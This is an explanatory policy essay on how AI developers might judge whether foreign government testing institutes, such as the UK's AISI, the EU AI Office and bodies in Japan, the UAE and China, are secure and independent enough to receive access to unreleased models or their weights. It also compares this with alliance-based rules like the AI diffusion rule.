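AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* explains that the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute also works closely with the NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. A developer should therefore assume that ministers and intelligence officials could see what it supplies. Many American developers would probably accept that, especially as their own government tests the same models.

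AISI's record supports letting it test an unreleased model that stays on the developer's servers. Before it runs cyber tests with the safeguards off, AISI should show an outside reviewer that its new controls work. Nothing it has published would justify sending it the weights of a leading model, because a tester can be good at finding flaws without having a building secure enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

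The EU's AI Office has a stronger legal position. Article 78 of the AI Act, which also governs sharing with foreign regulators, requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code and to have adequate cybersecurity. But this requirement isn't evidence that the Commission has met it. If the office passed an outside security test, that could justify letting it go straight to unreleased models.

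While the European Commission was negotiating with Anthropic over Mythos, a spokesman said it had access to OpenAI's specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios. OpenAI's apparent willingness to provide the model doesn't show how the Commission protects test results. The AI Office shouldn't fail the assessment just because it is a regulator, even though developers may be nervous that a test could lead to a penalty. If that were enough, a company could avoid an inspection by claiming that the inspector might find something.

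**Japan.** Japan's institute belongs to the same international network as AISI, but membership involves no security test. FDA has certified two Japanese drug authorities, and the EBA has found the Japanese financial regulator's secrecy regime equivalent. Those findings make it likely that Japan could pass, but they don't cover the institute. It sits inside a government-backed information technology agency, so an assessor can't assume that the civil-service secrecy law that applies to the financial regulator also applies there. The missing answers may be easy to obtain, and the institute could then move up quickly.

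**The United Arab Emirates.** The UAE is not among the network members listed in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The UAE would first have to name the agency that would receive a model, because a sender can't assess a whole government. Independence would probably be the hardest test, because the country has its own AI industry and a state agency that tests an American model may face pressure to share the results with local developers. The UAE could address this concern by keeping the testers' systems separate and letting an outsider see who can open their files.

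Filtered queries to a released model would be reasonable in the meantime. If the model is already on sale in the UAE, the government gains little that local companies can't buy. Refusing the agency access would protect almost nothing and leave it without practice.

**China.** The EBA's finding on China's financial regulator covers bank secrets, so it isn't evidence of how well China would protect information about AI. The American agencies' warning about distillation concerns companies rather than the Chinese government, but those companies might want to use a testing body's account. A sender would need good evidence that the body could refuse them, which would be very difficult to verify from outside.

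Some sharing would still be worthwhile. If an American tester found that a widely used model could help someone make a biological weapon, Chinese officials would need to know, as any drug regulator needs to know about a poisoned medicine. The warning could describe the danger and name the affected model without explaining how to reproduce the result. China could send similar warnings about its own companies' models, which people in many countries use.

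### What a tester can offer in return

Governments rarely have a model of equal value to exchange, but they can give a developer information that it can't easily produce itself. AISI points out that state testers can draw on national security information when they assess a model. A company may not know, or be allowed to know, which steps in making a weapon are hardest. A government specialist can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make one.

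Using that expertise creates a problem because the developer may be unable to give classified information equal protection. If the explanation for a bad result is classified, the institute can't just email it to the developer. The developer needs a few employees with security clearances, or the institute has to write an unclassified version detailed enough to act on. Otherwise the developer learns that its model failed but not what to fix. The two should agree on how to handle such results before the test begins.

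Testing tools are easier to share. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's tools, and that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. The international network completed its first guide to good testing practice in July 2026. AISI also plans to work with developers on secure AI development, as described in its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). If several governments use similar methods, a developer doesn't have to explain its model from scratch to each one.

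Smaller institutes can contribute too. Kenya is a member of the network, and its institute could test whether a model's safeguards work as well in Swahili as in English. The institute wouldn't need the weights to do that, and a developer might struggle to hire people who know the local languages and politics well enough.

Developers should not count a favourable report as something a government gives in return for access. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside testing can reveal dangers that a developer has missed and give the public more reason to trust its safety claims. Both benefits depend on the tester being free to criticise. If developers alone decide which governments are secure enough, they could disqualify an institute for criticising them. Somebody else, such as a panel of security specialists that several companies and governments pay for, should therefore carry out the assessment.

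### Sorting countries by alliance

The US government had already designed a simpler system. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which covered exports of advanced chips and the storage of some model weights. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that it divided the world into three groups:

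- Close allies faced almost no restrictions.
- Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, could receive neither the chips nor the controlled weights.
- Most other countries could buy chips up to certain limits, with extra scrutiny for large computing centres.

The rule controlled the weights of models trained on the largest computing clusters. Companies could export them only to organisations headquartered in the closely allied countries, and only under strict cybersecurity standards. Being based in an allied country therefore made an organisation eligible to apply, but it still had to meet the security standards to receive the weights. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but a week earlier the Trump administration was planning to repeal it.

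Both approaches put Britain near the top and China at the bottom. They disagree more about the countries in between. The rule left Poland, Portugal and Switzerland out of the favoured group, even though the FDA has certified Portuguese and Swiss regulators to receive American trade secrets. Certification for drug secrets doesn't qualify a regulator to hold AI weights, but it shows that a country outside the favoured group can have a trustworthy agency. The rule also split the EU, so it would have been awkward to apply to the AI Office, which works on behalf of every member state.

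Sorting by alliance is quick, and companies can look up the answer without inspecting anyone's computers. It also takes account of the risk that goods or information will pass through a friendly country to a hostile one, which an assessment of one agency can miss. The Carnegie Endowment's paper favours a revised version with more countries in the preferred group, and warns that the American government doesn't have enough staff to negotiate dozens of individual deals along with thousands of licences.

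Thousands of companies buy chips, but only a few government bodies test unreleased models, so properly assessing ten or twenty of them would be manageable. A mistake also has greater consequences with model weights than with chips, and a loyal ally can still have an institute with badly protected computers.

A government can also use an assessment to learn which weaknesses it needs to fix. The diffusion rule did not specify how a country could move into the favoured group. The Carnegie Endowment article recommends making clear that promotion is possible but keeping the exact requirements vague, to preserve American bargaining power. That may help in negotiations, but it would be a poor way to improve security, because a government can't fix the weakness that disqualified it without knowing what it was.

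The sender could first use alliances to screen out countries that are likely to use a model against it, then use the tests to decide how much access each agency in the remaining countries should get. The screen should be narrow. It makes sense to exclude a hostile military from testing a cyber model, but much less sense to exclude Switzerland because it isn't on a list of allies.

### Do the tests favour rich allies?

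To some extent, these tests favor rich countries and those that already have access. Few countries could afford an isolated building, round-the-clock monitoring and intensive vetting for one testing institute. A government also can't show that it has protected a sensitive model until it has received one. Britain has a record to examine largely because developers chose to work with it early.

Lowering the security standard for model weights would be the wrong way to help poorer countries qualify for access. A stolen model can do as much damage whether it was taken from a poor country or a rich one, and people in poor countries may have the weakest defences against its misuse. But most of the cost of meeting the standard arises only when an institute wants its own copy of the model. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the institute needs trustworthy staff, secure laptops and a good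 secrecy law, which many more countries can provide. Developers could also pay for visiting testers to work in their offices.

A new institute could build a record of its security practice without putting anyone's secrets at risk. It could take a model whose weights are already public, store it for six months as if it were secret, and invite specialists to try to steal it. A failure would do little harm beyond embarrassing the institute. Several small countries could share one institute, as EU members do with the AI Office, though they would need to agree on who could see its results.

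Money doesn't guarantee that a government will pass these tests. OpenAI and Anthropic are well funded and reportedly still can't keep out state hackers, and the UAE could buy an excellent building without settling who may read the files inside. Sorting governments by alliance instead would be harder on many poorer countries, because they couldn't change their group by working carefully.

Some inequality would remain, because a government that receives only test results has to trust whoever ran the tests and may find that nobody examined the problems its citizens care about. Members of the network could reduce the inequality by letting institutes with less access propose tests for the others to run.

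### Can the tests disguise a political choice?

A government that wants to refuse for other reasons can easily use a security requirement as an excuse. Anthropic has faced this in the United States, where the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In March 2026, a federal court granted a preliminary injunction and found that the Pentagon was punishing the company rather than protecting national security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

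The same article reports that in April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120. Officials worried about misuse, but they also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the model for federal agencies. A foreign applicant with perfect security could therefore still have been left out because the American government wanted the capacity.

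Technical tests could make this worse if officials kept the criteria secret and announced only that an applicant had failed. Officials could also ask one country for a questionnaire and another for a full inspection. The independence criterion is particularly easy to abuse, because it requires a judgement about how another government behaves, and almost any regulator has some connection to a ministry.

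The best protection is to separate the finding on whether an applicant passes the tests from the decision to grant access. Specialists would apply published criteria and tell the applicant which tests it had passed and what it needed to fix. Politicians could still refuse an applicant that had passed, but they would have to give another reason, such as a trade dispute or a shortage of computing power. The specialists should apply the same criteria to American agencies that receive the models. If those agencies couldn't pass, it would be hard to defend using the tests to keep out an ally.

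This separation might have made a difference for Britain in September. American officials could have cited AISI's July incident to justify delaying its access to new models, though they reportedly gave other reasons. With a published finding, Britain could have shown that it had fixed the July problems, and American officials would have had to defend the delay on those other grounds alone. Britain might still have lost the argument, but other allies would have known that Washington wanted something other than better security from them.
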